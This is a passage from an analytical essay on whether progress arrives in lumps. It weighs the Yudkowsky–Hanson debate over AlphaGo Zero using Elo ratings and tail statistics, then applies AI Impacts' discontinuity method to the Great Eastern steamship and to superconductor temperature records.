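Yudkowsky's theory may not have predicted such a program much better than Hanson's did. Yudkowsky admits that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and that he lost money betting against the speed of its gains. Hanson replied in 2017 that software has long had simple, general tools that outperform people at narrow tasks, such as sorting lists and linear regression. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another of these tools and doubted that any small number of them would add up to general intelligence. Still, someone who thinks ability comes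 mainly from accumulated knowledge should have been a little surprised that a program did better without that knowledge. AlphaGo Zero is therefore weak evidence for Yudkowsky, at least on the value of human knowledge.

### Hanson's analogy

On Overcoming Bias in March 2018, Hanson explained why lumpiness matters so much here. If AI progress comes in a few big lumps, a team that finds one could jump far ahead of everyone else. If it comes in many small ones, no team gets far ahead. His argument about AlphaGo Zero has four premises:

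1. Advances in AI come from a stable distribution of sizes.
2. The shape of that distribution is already well known, because a vast literature on innovation finds that most of the value comes from many small innovations.
3. One very large draw should therefore barely move the estimate, as with one huge attack or earthquake.
4. Two large draws in a row would be stronger evidence.

In the comments on his 2017 reply, he had also argued that if a large advance is evidence of lumpier progress, then every day without one is evidence against it, and that over the whole record the two may cancel out. Someone who expects one such advance a decade, and sees one after nine years without any, has no reason to change the expected rate. This is a good reply to people who update their estimates only when there is exciting news.

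### The size of the jump

The first premise needs a measure of size. For Go, the obvious one is the Elo rating, a scale of playing strength on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Silver and colleagues rated the AlphaGo versions in a single tournament:

| Program | Date of match or announcement | Elo rating | Gain | Gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | | |
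| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | 595 | 119 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 1,119 | 112 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 327 | 36 |

By this measure AlphaGo Zero was the smallest of the three steps. AlphaGo Master already used Zero's algorithm and network design, together with human games and hand-made features. If Master and Zero are counted as one advance, it gained 1,446 points in 19 months, or 76 a month, which is still slower than the step before. The first AlphaGo may have been a larger jump than any of these. A chart in Silver and Hassabis's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), shows the earlier program Crazy Stone at about 1,900, more than 1,200 points below AlphaGo Fan.

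Hardware complicates the comparison. AlphaGo Zero played on a single machine with 4 of Google's TPU chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48, so the ratings understate how much AlphaGo Zero improved for its hardware. The first AlphaGo, however, improved less for its hardware than its strength suggested. Brundage, in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), quotes the president of the British Go Association, who called the win over Fan Hui a "large, sudden jump in strength". But the largest version of that program ran on 280 GPUs and 1,920 CPUs, far more than had been reported for any earlier Go program. Brundage thought it was perhaps a few years ahead of schedule, and that it might not be off the trend at all after adjusting for hardware, data and effort. Another commentator at the time put it at least a decade ahead.

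The choice of scale matters even more than the hardware. *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, defends an earlier post that described a nearly linear rise in chess programs' Elo ratings over decades. Some readers had objected that steady gains in Elo are exponential gains in quality. That reading is possible because every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten. The step to AlphaGo Master was 3.4 times the step to AlphaGo Zero in Elo points, but Master's step multiplied the odds of winning by about 630 and Zero's by 6.6. If Elo gains follow an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, the same gains expressed as odds follow a power law, which has a heavy tail.

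Hanson measured AI progress by ability across a range of tasks about as broad as the world economy. By that measure, AlphaGo Zero was a very small advance, however strongly it played. This argument seems to defend his position better than the analogy with terrorism, because it does not depend on the shape of any distribution's tail.

Chess, the field closest to Go, provides some evidence for stability. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* reports no jump worth more than ten years of progress in the best chess program's rating between 1984 and 2018. The one notable jump it reports is apparently the chess discontinuity mentioned earlier, although it dates the jump to 2008 and puts it at four years. But chess is one narrow field, and its steady record can't show that AI as a whole has a stable distribution.

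### Twenty past advances instead of a thousand

The third premise depends on how many past events there are. With 1,000 past attacks, adding an attack 275 times the minimum size hardly changed the estimated tail exponent. The table below repeats that calculation with fewer past events, all drawn from a power law with an exponent of 2.40. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured such an exponent for AI.

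| Past advances | Exponent after the extreme draw | Estimated chance that an advance is this large |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.39 | from 1 in 2,600 to 1 in 2,460 |
| 100 | 2.31 | from 1 in 2,600 to 1 in 1,580 |
| 20 | 2.06 | from 1 in 2,600 to 1 in 375 |

With 20 past advances, the same draw makes another like it look about seven times as likely, because the old estimate was imprecise. The standard error of the exponent is roughly (α − 1) ÷ √n, which is 0.04 for 1,000 events and 0.31 for 20. The fall from 2.40 to 2.06 is only a little over one standard error, so the draw is consistent with the old estimate.

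The effect also depends on the size of the new advance. Adding one ten times the minimum size to the same 20 lowers the exponent only to 2.27 and raises the estimated chance of another that large from 4.0% to 5.4%. If AlphaGo Zero was an advance of about this size, Hanson's conclusion mostly holds even with a short history.

The row of the table that applies to AI depends on the reference class. Strong Go programs account for only a handful of advances, and AI as a whole for perhaps a few dozen notable ones. To get to a thousand, Hanson has to include innovations from other fields, which is legitimate only if advances in AI have the same distribution of sizes as innovations elsewhere. Yudkowsky's side doubted that they do, so Hanson's second premise assumes much of what the argument is meant to establish.

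A compromise is to take the starting estimate from other fields and revise it using AI's own record. How quickly to revise it depends on how much lumpiness varies between fields. If all fields are about equally lumpy, the starting estimate should count as much as many observations, and one Go program should hardly change it. If lumpiness varies widely, the few advances in AI itself should count for much more.

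### The citation test

Yudkowsky complained on a podcast with the writer Sam Harris that if Hanson's theory were wrong, people might not find out before the world ended. Hanson responded by proposing a test based on a prediction that anyone could check immediately.

The test uses each paper's citation count, c, as a rough measure of the size of its advance. Dividing c by c₀, the average for all papers in the same discipline and year, removes differences in how much each discipline cites. According to a March 2018 paper in *Science* that Hanson drew on, the resulting distributions for most disciplines lie on the same curve, close to a log-normal. If a few large ideas account for an unusually large share of progress in machine learning, its papers should depart from that curve, with more of the citations going to the top few. Hanson expected recent machine learning to look much like other fields.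 He thought there would be enough data to test even the claim that only machine learning was lumpy, and only in the last five years.

The shape of a log-normal distribution with an average of 1 depends only on σ, the spread of the logarithms. For example, the top 1% of papers receive 11% of all citations if σ = 1.1 and 20% if σ = 1.5. A difference of that size would be easy to see in a field with thousands of papers a year.

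Hanson pointed out the most serious weakness, which is that citations might depend on an advance's rank within its field rather than its size. The best paper of the year would then get the same multiple of the average number of citations whether it was twice or a hundred times as important as the next. Ranks have the same distribution in every field, so every field would produce the same citation curve, however lumpy its progress was. Hanson considered this unlikely and wanted clear evidence that lumpiness varies between fields before taking the possibility seriously.

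Hanson may have dismissed it too quickly. The passage he quotes from *Science* also explains the curve's shape by a process in which highly cited papers attract more citations, which could produce similar curves in very different fields. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that even mathematics fits the common curve, although people think of it as a field of a few powerful results. He took this as evidence that mathematics isn't especially lumpy, but it could equally mean that citations are a poor way to detect lumpiness.

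Readers of Hanson's blog objected that companies have good reasons to keep valuable advances secret, and that a count of academic citations would miss them. Hanson replied that the people who called recent progress lumpy were pointing to published results, so published results were a fair place to look. His reply answers the argument from AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in *Nature*, but it doesn't rule out large advances that companies kept secret.

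Another reader brought up the first nuclear bomb, for which many small improvements each added nothing to the largest possible explosion until together they took it from zero to 22 kilotons. The citations to that research could be spread quite evenly even though the capability arrived all at once. The test also can't detect a change in the overall rate of progress. If every paper in a field became twice as important and was cited twice as often, dividing by the average would leave the curve unchanged.

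Hanson later suggested that a more direct measure would be whether patent values and patent citations are more unequally distributed in computing and AI than in other fields. Patents cover some industrial work that academic papers miss. Patent values would also avoid the problem with ranks because they are amounts of money, but patent citations might not.

### A second lump or the same one

DeepMind seemed to supply Hanson's second large draw within two months, when it presented AlphaZero in December 2017. AlphaZero used a similar method to learn chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. It beat leading programs in all three games, defeating Stockfish in chess, Elmo in shogi, and, in Go, a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days (Silver, 2018). MuZero followed in 2019. It learned without being told the rules and also played Atari video games.

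These results were not independent, because they came from the same laboratory and used the same basic idea. Once that idea had worked in Go, it was likely to work in chess whether or not AI progress is unusually lumpy. To use invented figures, if AlphaZero's success had a probability of 70% under the old distribution and 90% under a lumpier one, it would multiply the odds of the lumpier one by only about 1.3. In the earlier two-jump example, an independent jump multiplied the odds of a new regime by ten.

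AlphaZero and MuZero are better evidence about the size of the first advance. A method that masters several games is a bigger discovery than one that masters only Go, so AlphaGo Zero was a larger single advance than it first appeared. But *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* points out that DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II needed human games to get started. StarCraft hides information from the players and is closer to the real world than Go is.

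Large ideas also leave room for smaller improvements. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* estimates that AlphaZero, a year later, needed an eighth of the computation to reach AlphaGo Zero's level. Other teams could also build on the published method, though DeepMind still had an advantage in training hardware. On 25 October 2017, a week after the announcement, the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto released Leela Zero, an open-source program based on DeepMind's paper.

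One commenter on Hanson's 2017 reply argued that AlphaGo Zero was already a third or fourth data point. By then, neural networks had transformed image recognition and learned to play Atari games, and AlphaGo Zero's network design came from work on images. These successes were more varied than the series from AlphaGo Zero to MuZero, but they also had a common cause in neural networks and the hardware to train them.

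Several successes from one cause are weak evidence that AI produces many separate large lumps, but stronger evidence that the cause is important and that progress may have become faster. Like terrorist attacks after 2001, AI advances could become more frequent without becoming larger on average. Hanson's analogy is about the size of advances, so it doesn't rule out that possibility.

### Hanson's view in 2019

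When AI Impacts interviewed Hanson in September 2019, he said the current AI boom looked much like those of the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s. In each, people pointed to impressive demonstrations of things computers hadn't been able to do before. He called AlphaGo a lump, but said it was in line with the lumpiness of the previous 70 years of computer innovation. He thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away.

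Hanson also recalled a blog post, possibly Brundage's, which found that AlphaGo was ahead of the trend relative to time but not relative to computing resources. For Hanson, this made AlphaGo less exceptional. But it also means that the rate of progress depends on how fast those resources grow. If companies spend much more on computation every year, progress can stay on the computation trend and still get ahead of the trend over time.

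Hanson said that innovations that greatly improved a system's performance would change his mind. He suggested experiments that vary a system's architecture, meaning its basic design, and the effort put into it, to see how much each matters. An architecture that improved performance by 10% would be worth having but would not let one team leap ahead, whereas one that improved it by a factor of 100 would.

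Silver and colleagues had already run something close to this in 2017. They trained four networks on the same set of games, using either the old or the new type of network, and either separate networks for choosing moves and judging positions or one network for both. The new type added over 600 Elo points, and combining the two networks added around 600 more. A lead of 1,200 points means odds of winning of about 1,000 to 1. Architecture therefore mattered a great deal in Go, which fits Hanson's 2017 remark that it can matter a lot in simple tools for specific tasks. He was doubtful about broad systems, which the experiment did not test.

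### What followed

Hanson's reading has held up reasonably well for Go itself. AlphaGo Zero was a large advance, but it continued a series that was already rising fast, and its gain in playing strength over AlphaGo Master was modest. It was the first version of AlphaGo to need no human games.

The most general AI systems of the following years did not share that feature. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* notes that language models such as GPT-4 learned from a large fraction of everything people have written, which fits Hanson's view that accumulated human knowledge matters, though it finds the predictions on this point too vague for either man to claim victory. Overall, the review puts Hanson slightly ahead. It favors his views on the importance of computing power and on how easily improvements spread between AI projects. It favors Yudkowsky's view over Hanson's expectations that hand-coded databases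 of facts were a promising approach and that emulations of human brains would probably come before other forms of AI.

Yudkowsky's point about simplicity has held up better. In 2017 a reader who leaned towards Hanson said he would change his mind if AI systems kept gaining ability over the years without becoming more complex. GPT-3, which handled a wide range of language tasks, was mostly a single very large network of one standard type. The review says this looks good for Yudkowsky, but reports finding no clear prediction of it in the original debate.

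Hanson's comparison with earlier booms has held up worst. By 2023, a single network could write, translate and program, a breadth that no earlier boom had produced. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* observes that machine learning had advanced much faster than brain emulation, and that the researcher Paul Christiano had taken over from Hanson in arguing for gradual progress. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later post in which Hanson still expected much faster economic growth to begin only "sometime in the next few centuries".

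In the 2019 interview, Hanson reasoned that AI was not close and that progress was not very lumpy, so it would not arrive soon. That conclusion also requires the rate of progress to stay about the same. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred small ways, which is how Hanson expected innovation to work. But a hundred small advances can arrive within a few years as easily as over several decades, and the distribution of their sizes would be the same either way.

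## The Great Eastern, 1858: ranking a jump against past jumps

On 31 January 1858, after a failed attempt the previous November, workers in London launched the iron steamship *Great Eastern* into the Thames. It was 211 metres long, could carry 4,000 passengers and enough coal to reach Australia without refuelling, and weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, expected one huge ship to be faster and cheaper to run than several smaller ones.

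AlphaGo Zero had only a few predecessors, and its advance had no agreed unit of size. Ships have centuries of recorded tonnages, so we can calculate both the *Great Eastern*'s discontinuity in years and its percentile rank, the share of comparable past advances that were smaller.

### Converting the jump to years

In AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers first looked for measures that people care about and that have usable records. They excluded any that would jump for trivial reasons, such as weekly deliveries of seltzer to one researcher's street.

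Next they estimate the earlier rate of progress. They judge whether the data so far look linear or exponential and where the current trend began, then take the average rate between the first and last points of that trend. They repeat this judgement at each new data point and generally accept a faster trend only after two jumps in a row.

Finally, AI Impacts divides the new advance by the earlier rate of progress and subtracts the years since the last record. In its example, the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and progress had been running at two units a year. A new record of 800 units adds 200 units, or 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the five years leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. Because of this subtraction, a century without progress followed by a century's worth at once does not count as a discontinuity.

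*Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives a real example from suspension bridges. The longest span grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, or 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge in New York beat the record by more than 500 metres, about 130 years of progress at that rate. This assumes that the record grew by a fixed number of metres each year. If it grew by a fixed percentage, about 1.1% a year, the bridge was only 54 years ahead.

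For the *Great Eastern* there is no long record of the largest ships of every kind. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) therefore compares it with the Royal Navy's largest warships, which grew from 1,522 tons in 1637 to 3,853 tons in 1855. (The tons are an old measure of cargo capacity, calculated from length and width.) With exponential growth, the calculation uses logarithms:

- Earlier growth rate: ln(3,853 ÷ 1,522) ÷ 218 years = 0.426% a year
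- Growth in the jump to 22,990 tons: ln(22,990 ÷ 3,853) ÷ 0.00426 = 419 years' worth
- Discontinuity: 419 − 3 = 416 years

Weight gives nearly the same answer, 407 years.

Warships are a better stand-in for all ships than they may seem. The liner *Persia*, the largest ship in the world in 1855, was only slightly bigger than the largest warships. In earlier years, the largest ship of any kind was at least as big as the largest warship. So the size record for all ships can't have risen much faster up to 1855 than the record for warships.

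### The trend before the jump

The 416-year figure depends almost entirely on the growth rate in the first line of the calculation. In the table below, the figures of 416 and 11 years are from AI Impacts. The others come from applying the same method to a different curve, period or type of ship.

| Trend before 1858 | Discontinuity |
|---|---|
| Warships from 1637, straight line | about 1,790 years |
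| Warships from 1637, exponential | 416 years |
| Warships from 1804, exponential | about 210 years |
| Warships from 1832, exponential | about 110 years |
| Passenger steamships from 1831, exponential | about 42 years |
| Warships from 1637, hyperbola | 11 years |

The estimate shrinks with a later starting date because warships were growing faster by then. Passenger steamships had started small and grown faster still.

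The hyperbola comes from AI Impacts' finding that 1 ÷ tonnage³ in the naval data fell along a nearly straight line, which would reach zero in about 1869. Tonnage on the curve goes to infinity at that date, so no ship launched in 1858 could be more than about 11 years early, whatever its size. A 10,000-ton ship would have been ten and a half years early, almost as early as the 22,990-ton *Great Eastern*.

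Up to the 1850s, the hyperbola describes the warships well. The naval tonnage series contains eleven jumps of ten years or more between 1637 and 1876 when measured against AI Impacts' usual linear and exponential trends, but none when measured against the hyperbola. Because growth was speeding up, the average rate since 1637 was always below the current rate, so one ordinary ship after another looked like a jump. But the hyperbola implies infinitely large ships in 1869, which makes it useless for judging a ship launched so close to that date.

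In *Discontinuous Progress*, an independent investigation, Sempere measured the ship by length. The *Great Eastern* was not quite twice as long as the ships before it, and he puts the discontinuity at about 40 years. This is far below the 416 years based on tonnage, probably because he compared the ship with nineteenth-century passenger ships, which give about 42 years even when measured by tonnage. The use of length instead of tonnage can't be the main reason for the difference. If ships keep their proportions, volume rises with the cube of length. Switching from length to volume therefore triples both the logarithm of the jump and the yearly growth rate, so an exponential trend gives the same number of years either way.

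### After the launch

The *Great Eastern* kept its record for length until 1899, for tonnage until 1901 and for passenger capacity until 1913. According to a trade-journal article about the liner *Aquitania* (archived at Maritime History of the Great Lakes), new ships had taken the title of longest or largest with "persistent regularity" for seventy years, except while the *Great Eastern* existed.

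Passenger ships grew at about the same average rate before and after the *Great Eastern*. Leaving that ship out, the tonnage record for passenger steamships rose by 3.9% a year from 1831 to 1857 and by 4.0% a year from 1857 to 1901. Growth after 1857 was about 3.5% a year until 1888 and 5.4% after that, so any acceleration came thirty years after the launch. Someone who extended the existing steamship trend in 1857 would have expected a ship of the *Great Eastern*'s tonnage in 1900, one year before the liner *Celtic* passed it. This accuracy is partly luck, because a trend starting with Brunel's *Great Britain* in 1843 would have given a date of about 2056.

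The Great Eastern wasn't a level jump either, because other shipbuilders continued from their earlier sizes and took four decades to catch up. The reason seems to have been commercial. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the ship apparently never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss for years, until new owners used it to lay a transatlantic telegraph cable. AI Impacts attributes its size to a combination of technical innovation and poor financial decisions. A ship that big was possible before it was worth building, so the size record depended on what someone would pay for as well as what engineers could do.

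Warship growth rose from about 1.6% a year between 1832 and 1855 to about 4.1% a year between 1855 and 1876. The likely cause is the switch to iron hulls, because wooden hulls had reached their practical limit. *Warrior*, one of the first two iron-hulled armoured warships, was a 77-year jump in naval tonnage in 1860. The *Great Eastern* was also an early iron ship, and some historians say its builder, John Scott Russell, influenced *Warrior*'s design. In 1858, the *Great Eastern*'s iron hull was therefore a better reason to expect larger warships than the size of its jump.

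### Rank among earlier ships

The naval series contains 19 record-setting ships up to 1855, which gives 18 steps from one record to the next. The largest was the 21% increase to the *Duke of Wellington* in 1852. If the *Great Eastern* counts as the next step, the increase was nearly 500%, more than warships had grown in the previous two centuries. All 18 earlier steps were smaller, so its percentile rank is 100%.

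If the steps are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, the largest of 21 steps is as likely to come last as anywhere else. A new advance therefore beats 20 earlier ones with probability 1 in 21, or 4.8%, whether the distribution of sizes has a heavy tail or a thin one. For the *Great Eastern* the probability is 1 in 19, or 5.3%, and a larger ship would not have lowered it. The probability can't fall to 1% until there are 99 earlier advances to beat.

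The same reasoning shows how often the largest advance so far should occur in a process that never changes. The first advance is the largest so far by default, the second with probability 1/2, the third with probability 1/3, and so on. Over 100 advances, the expected number is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 = 5.2

About three of the five records come among the first ten advances, when there are few earlier ones to beat. Each time, people can correctly say that no earlier advance was as large, even though the process behind the advances has not changed.

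Ranking jumps, like ranking terrorist attacks, ignores how far the new record beat the old one. The *Duke of Wellington* was a larger jump than any of the 16 before it, which has a probability of 1 in 17. By rank, it was about as remarkable as the *Great Eastern*, though it added 21% to the previous record and the *Great Eastern* added nearly 500%. Tail models like those fitted to the attacks also use the size of the jump, but they need an assumption about the shape of the tail.

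Exchangeability is an assumption too, and the warships probably violated it before 1858. The step to *Queen* in 1839 was the largest naval step up to then, and the next one, to the *Duke of Wellington*, was larger still. If the steps were exchangeable, the probability that these two, the sixteenth and seventeenth, would both set records was 1/16 × 1/17, or 1 in 272. That figure should be discounted because the pair was picked out afterwards, but it suggests that the steps were already getting larger, which would make another record more likely than 1 in 19.

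### A wider reference class

Nineteen steps are too few to show how common such jumps are. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until 2020) examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from cotton gins to particle accelerators. The researchers collected around ninety suggestions through social media, personal contacts and a bounty for promising examples, then chose from these trends that seemed likely to contain a jump and for which they could find data.

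The researchers counted 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, 39 of them of at least a hundred. Many departed from trends too sparse or irregular for anyone to predict the next point with confidence. They called a discontinuity robust if it clearly departed from an established trend, and only 14 were both robust and at least a hundred years in size. These 14 came from ten events, because one event can appear in several trends. The *Great Eastern* is among the ten, along with the first nuclear weapons and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic.

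On average, these large robust jumps made up 1.4% of the new data points in a trend but 14% of its total progress, so most progress still came from other advances. Grace found large jumps more common than she had expected, and the collection contains many more than the five or so that AI Impacts had verified earlier.

AI Impacts' figure of 416 years gives the *Great Eastern* a different percentile rank in each reference class. The comparison below counts each event once, at its largest value.

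| Reference class | Others in the class | Smaller than the *Great Eastern* | Percentile rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier steps in the naval series | 18 | 18 | 100% |
| Events with a jump of at least 10 years | 62 | 50 | 81% |
| Events with a large robust jump | 9 | 4 | 44% |

If the class were all new data points, including ordinary ones, the rank would be roughly 99%. All four figures are correct, so a percentile means little without its reference class. The rank also depends on the fitted trend. If the trend made the ship a jump of only 11 years, it would be near the bottom of the list of jumps.

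Ranking by years also favours slow-moving technologies. In 1569, Beauvais Cathedral was only two metres taller than the next tallest freestanding structure then in existence, but such structures had been getting taller so slowly that this counts as a jump of 138 years. In 1957, pellets launched into space beat the altitude record more than 600-fold, but this counts as only 35 years because the record had been rising so fast. Ranking by the size of the increase would reverse their order.

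### What the collection puts a limit on

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had a large robust jump at some point in the period studied. AI Impacts describes the frequencies as a loose upper bound for similar trends because the researchers went looking for jumps. The share would probably have been lower if they had chosen comparable trends at random.

The bound applies to an average, not to every trend. The three trends for transatlantic speed contributed four of the ten events. For aircraft, Grace suggests this happened because planes got faster every year, but none of that progress counted until one could fly the whole distance, and then all of it counted at once. A trend with a threshold like this could easily have more large jumps than the average in AI Impacts' collection.

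These 38 trends may contain more than 88 jumps, because the researchers studied some trends for only part of their history and may have missed some jumps. Large jumps may also have contributed more than 14% of progress, since that figure excludes the 25 jumps of a century or more that the researchers judged not to be robust.

The way AI Impacts selected its cases is less of a problem for someone who looks into a technology because people already call it a breakthrough, since that person is choosing cases in much the same way. In 18 of the 38 trends, AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years. One of these was the error rate in image recognition, despite the fame of AlexNet, a 2012 neural network. A reputation for sudden progress is therefore fairly weak evidence of a measurable jump.

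### Whether large jumps cluster

AI Impacts' 88 jumps of at least ten years were concentrated in certain trends. Only 20 of the 38 trends had any, and 14 of those had two or more. If the jumps had fallen at random, about 34 trends would have had at least one. Measures of the size of objects had more than five each, compared with about two for trends in general.

The 14 large robust jumps show no such pattern. If they were scattered at random, we would expect them to fall in about 12 trends, with about two of those trends having more than one jump. AI Impacts found exactly 12 and two. There are few jumps, and some appear in more than one trend, so this agreement can't rule out clustering. But the collection provides little evidence that one very large, clear jump makes another likely in the same trend.

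The method affects both results, in opposite directions. Since the researchers wait for two jumps before they accept a faster trend, a single lasting change of rate can register as two jumps in a row, which exaggerates clustering. But after a large jump the trend is unclear, so the next jump is less likely to qualify as robust. The Pyramid of Djoser, in about 2650 BC, and the Meidum pyramid, about forty years later, were both jumps of more than a thousand years in the height of structures. Grace counts only Djoser's as robust because the trend was unclear after it, so the list of robust jumps leaves out a pair that would be evidence of clustering.

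The trends also differ in length and number of data points, and both affect how many jumps they can contain. A better test would compare the waiting times between jumps within each trend, as Yin and Wang did for records.

### Watching many series

The probabilities so far apply only if someone chose to study ships before knowing about the *Great Eastern*. But Sempere heard of it through a Facebook group, and people suggest examples to such groups because they are striking. Among 90 series, each with 18 earlier steps and no change in the underlying process, about five will have a newest step that is the largest so far.

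The same problem affects anyone who monitors technologies for signs of a new trend. In a single series, a jump that occurs once in a hundred years has a 1% chance in any one year. For someone who follows 50 independent series, the chance of at least one such jump in a year is

1 − 0.99^50 = 40%

If 50 independent series each have a 1% chance of a false alarm per year, the chance of at least one false alarm over five years is 92%. The simplest correction is to divide the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of series. To keep that chance at 1% a year across all 50, the limit for each series is 0.02%, so only a jump that occurs once in 5,000 years counts as a signal. Hardly any technology has a record long enough to estimate the size of such a jump from ranks, so the estimate would have to come from a tail model, which adds uncertainty.

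If the series tend to jump together, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is below 40%, but the false alarms come in groups and seem to confirm one another. It is also hard to know how many series to correct for, because nobody keeps a list of all the ships, bridges and engines that someone would have mentioned if they had been unusually large.

### Rank and the rate of later progress

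A high percentile can show that an advance was unusual for its reference class. By Bayes' rule, the *Great Eastern*'s 1 in 19 would raise the invented 2% starting chance of a new regime to at most 28%. A realistic figure is lower, partly because people noticed this record for its size.

The percentile can't show whether later progress will be faster. AI Impacts' data contain a hint that jumps in general are a warning of faster progress. Grace counted 15 trends with a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. So 14 of the 20 trends with jumps had a sharp change that coincided with a jump, while at most one of the 18 trends without jumps had any sharp change. Superconductors, the next case, are an example of a jump coinciding with a change of rate.

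Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, and the method could produce part of it. If progress speeds up from one unit a year to ten, without any sudden jump, and the next data point comes two years later, that point is 20 units above the last one. That is 20 years of progress at the old rate, so it counts as a discontinuity of 18 years. The figures also count trends rather than single jumps, so a trend with six jumps and one change of rate adds one to Grace's count, even though no change of rate followed five of the jumps.

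These figures show no sign that larger jumps predict faster progress better than smaller ones do, and a smaller jump can come with a greater increase in the rate of progress than a larger one. In 1956 a British research aircraft, the Fairey Delta 2, raised the airspeed record from 822 to 1,132 miles per hour. The record had been rising by 16 miles per hour a year, so this was a jump of 19 years, in the lowest third of AI Impacts' list. With the Fairey Delta 2, the rate increased to 129 miles per hour a year. The *Great Eastern* ranks above four-fifths of the other events on the list, but passenger ships grew at almost the same rate over the next four decades as they had before it.

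## High-temperature superconductors, 1986–1993: a jump followed by a few fast years

A superconductor is a material that loses all electrical resistance below a certain temperature, called its critical temperature. The Dutch physicist Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered the effect in 1911 in mercury, which becomes a superconductor at 4.2 kelvin (K), or 4.2 degrees above absolute zero. Room temperature is about 300 K. Cooling to 4 K requires liquid helium, which is expensive and awkward to handle, so physicists looked for materials with higher critical temperatures. The record rose slowly to 23 K by 1974, stayed there for twelve years, and then rose to 133 K between 1986 and 1993. Progress sped up with this jump, as it had not with the *Great Eastern*, but only for a few years.

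### From 4 to 133 kelvin

In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's research centre in Zurich, found superconductivity in a ceramic, lanthanum-barium copper oxide. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* notes that theory at the time apparently put the upper limit at about 30 K, and the ceramic exceeded it. According to Tweney, in *The Woodstock of Physics*, groups in Tokyo and Beijing confirmed the result, and in February 1987 the American physicist Paul Chu demonstrated superconductivity at 93 K. His compound contained yttrium in place of lanthanum. Nitrogen boils at 77 K, so cheap liquid nitrogen could now replace helium as the coolant.

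| Year | Material | Record | Discontinuity (AI Impacts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1911 | Mercury | 4.2 K | |
| 1941 | Niobium nitride | 16 K | 14 years |
| 1974 | Niobium-germanium | 23.2 K | |
| 1986 | Lanthanum-barium copper oxide | 35 K | 26 years |
| 1987 | Yttrium-barium copper oxide | 93 K | 140 years |
| 1987 | A bismuth-based copper oxide | 105 K | 10 years |
| By 1990 | Another copper oxide | 125 K | |
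| 1993 | A mercury-based copper oxide | 133 K | |

AI Impacts measured a change in the rate of progress from 0.41 K a year to 5.7 K a year, starting with the yttrium compound. The lower figure matches the average from 1911 to 1986 with the lanthanum compound included. Up to 1974, the average was 0.30 K a year. Relative to that slower trend, the yttrium compound was about 190 years ahead instead of 140, and the two jumps together were about 220 years ahead. In a July 1987 speech, President Reagan repeated a remark by the physicist Edward Teller that optimists had not expected these discoveries for another 200 years (Reagan Library, 1987), which is close to the estimates from the slower trend.

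The figure of 5.7 K a year must exclude the jump to 93 K, because a rise from 35 to 133 K in seven years averages 14 K a year. The two jumps raised the level by about 70 K, nearly two-thirds of the gain between 1974 and 1993. The rest came from the progress that followed, which was about fourteen times as fast as before the jumps.

### What observers could conclude in 1986, 1987 and 1993

The best reason to expect a new trend from the lanthanum compound was the material itself. It was a ceramic, hardly anyone had explored its chemical relatives, and it had passed the limit that theory seemed to set. The size of the advance alone was a poor reason, since niobium nitride had been 14 years ahead of the earlier trend in 1941 and the record rose by only 7 K over the next 33 years. In late 1986 an observer could reasonably have expected more records soon, but had no basis for saying how high they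 would go.

Within months, the yttrium compound showed that the new class had much better members. Chu's compound was a variation on the one from Zurich, so the two jumps were not independent, and the earlier two-jump calculation would overstate the evidence that large advances had become common in general. But the connection was a reason to expect further advances over the next few years, because researchers now knew which class of compounds to search.

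One year of data was not enough to tell how far or how fast the new ceramics would raise critical temperatures. Time's *Superconductors!*, a cover story of May 1987, quotes the physicist Douglas Scalapino, who compared the discoveries to the first four-minute mile, after which runner after runner broke the same barrier. Arno Penzias of Bell Labs told Time that critical temperatures had risen fourfold in a year and that another such rise would bring room-temperature superconductors in less than a year. By Time's figures, the best ceramic was then at 98 K. Four times that is 392 K, hotter than boiling water. If the record instead kept gaining about 75 K a year, it would reach 300 K in just under three years. At the pre-1986 rate, it would take almost seven centuries.

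The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) handled the uncertainty better. In 1988 it saw no reason to rule out room-temperature superconductivity within the next month or year, but it warned that progress could stall.

By 1993 the faster progress had lasted too long to be noise, but it was slowing. OTA's *High-Temperature Superconductivity in Perspective* (1990) gave the highest reproducible critical temperature as 125 K, which was 102 K above the record of early 1986. The record rose only 8 K in the next three years. At the average rate of 5.7 K a year, it would have reached 300 K in about 2022, but an observer who looked at the separate gains, and not just at a line through them, had good reason to doubt that the rate would last.

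### The record after 1993

The record at ordinary pressure rose five times in the seven years to 1993, then stayed at 133 K for more than three decades. If new records had kept arriving at random at the earlier rate, the chance of going four years without one would have been about 6%, and of going six and a half years about 1%. By 2000, the gap was fairly strong evidence that the fast period was over, though a cautious observer might have waited somewhat longer to conclude this, since records tend to come in bursts.

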